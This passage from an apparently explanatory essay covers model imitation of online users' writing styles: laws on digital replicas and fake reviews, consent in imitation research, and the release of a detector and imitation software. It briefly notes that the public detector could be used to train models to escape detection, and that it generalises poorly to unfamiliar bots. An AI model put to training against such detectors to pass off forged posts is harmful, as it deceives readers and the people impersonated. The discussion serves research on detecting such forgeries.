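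Laws on digital replicas offer little protection to an online user whose writing style a model imitates. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness, mainly against commercial use. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, defines a digital replica by voice or visual likeness. Copyright doesn't protect a writing style either, though it may protect passages that a model copies from someone's posts.

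Some deceptive text is relatively easy to regulate. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, whether a person or a model writes them. The rule needs no test of writing style because it targets a particular deception in a particular market. A similar rule for political comments would be much harder to write, because it would have to distinguish deceptive personas from the pseudonyms that ordinary users rely on.

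Enforcing any of these laws also requires knowing who broke it. The caretaker would probably have to get the forger's details from the forum, which may hold little more than an email address and some connection records. Collecting less data about users protects honest ones better, but it leaves a platform with less to give a court about a dishonest one.

### Consent and the release of research tools

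Researchers who build imitation systems face similar questions about consent. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the X users in their data never explicitly agreed to let a model reproduce how they communicate. The users had made their posts public, but that does not mean they agreed to be imitated. The researchers also recognise that someone could attribute the fabricated posts to the real people.

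Researchers can get consent on a small scale. Chen and colleagues profiled only people who had agreed to it, and Wu and colleagues' participants judged imitations of their own replies. Getting permission from the thousands of users in Trokhymovych and colleagues' dataset would be far harder, as some had last posted before 2019. A university ethics board approved that study, and the researchers replaced usernames with random identifiers and left out Reddit users whose names appeared as deleted or removed. SynthPAI avoids the consent problem because its users are invented.

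Trokhymovych and colleagues withheld the messages to protect users' privacy but published a trained detector and the software that generates imitations. They argue that the software uses well-known methods and that other researchers need it to prepare for existing threats. They say nobody should use the detector to train models to escape detection, though they can't enforce this once the files are public.

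Withholding the messages protects the people in the dataset, but it would not have protected the caretaker, because a forger can read his posts on the forum. Withholding the software would not have helped him much either, if its methods are as widely known as the researchers say. The case for publishing the software therefore depends largely on whether the detector works on forgeries from other models. The detector's accuracy on single posts fell sharply when the researchers tested it on unfamiliar bots.
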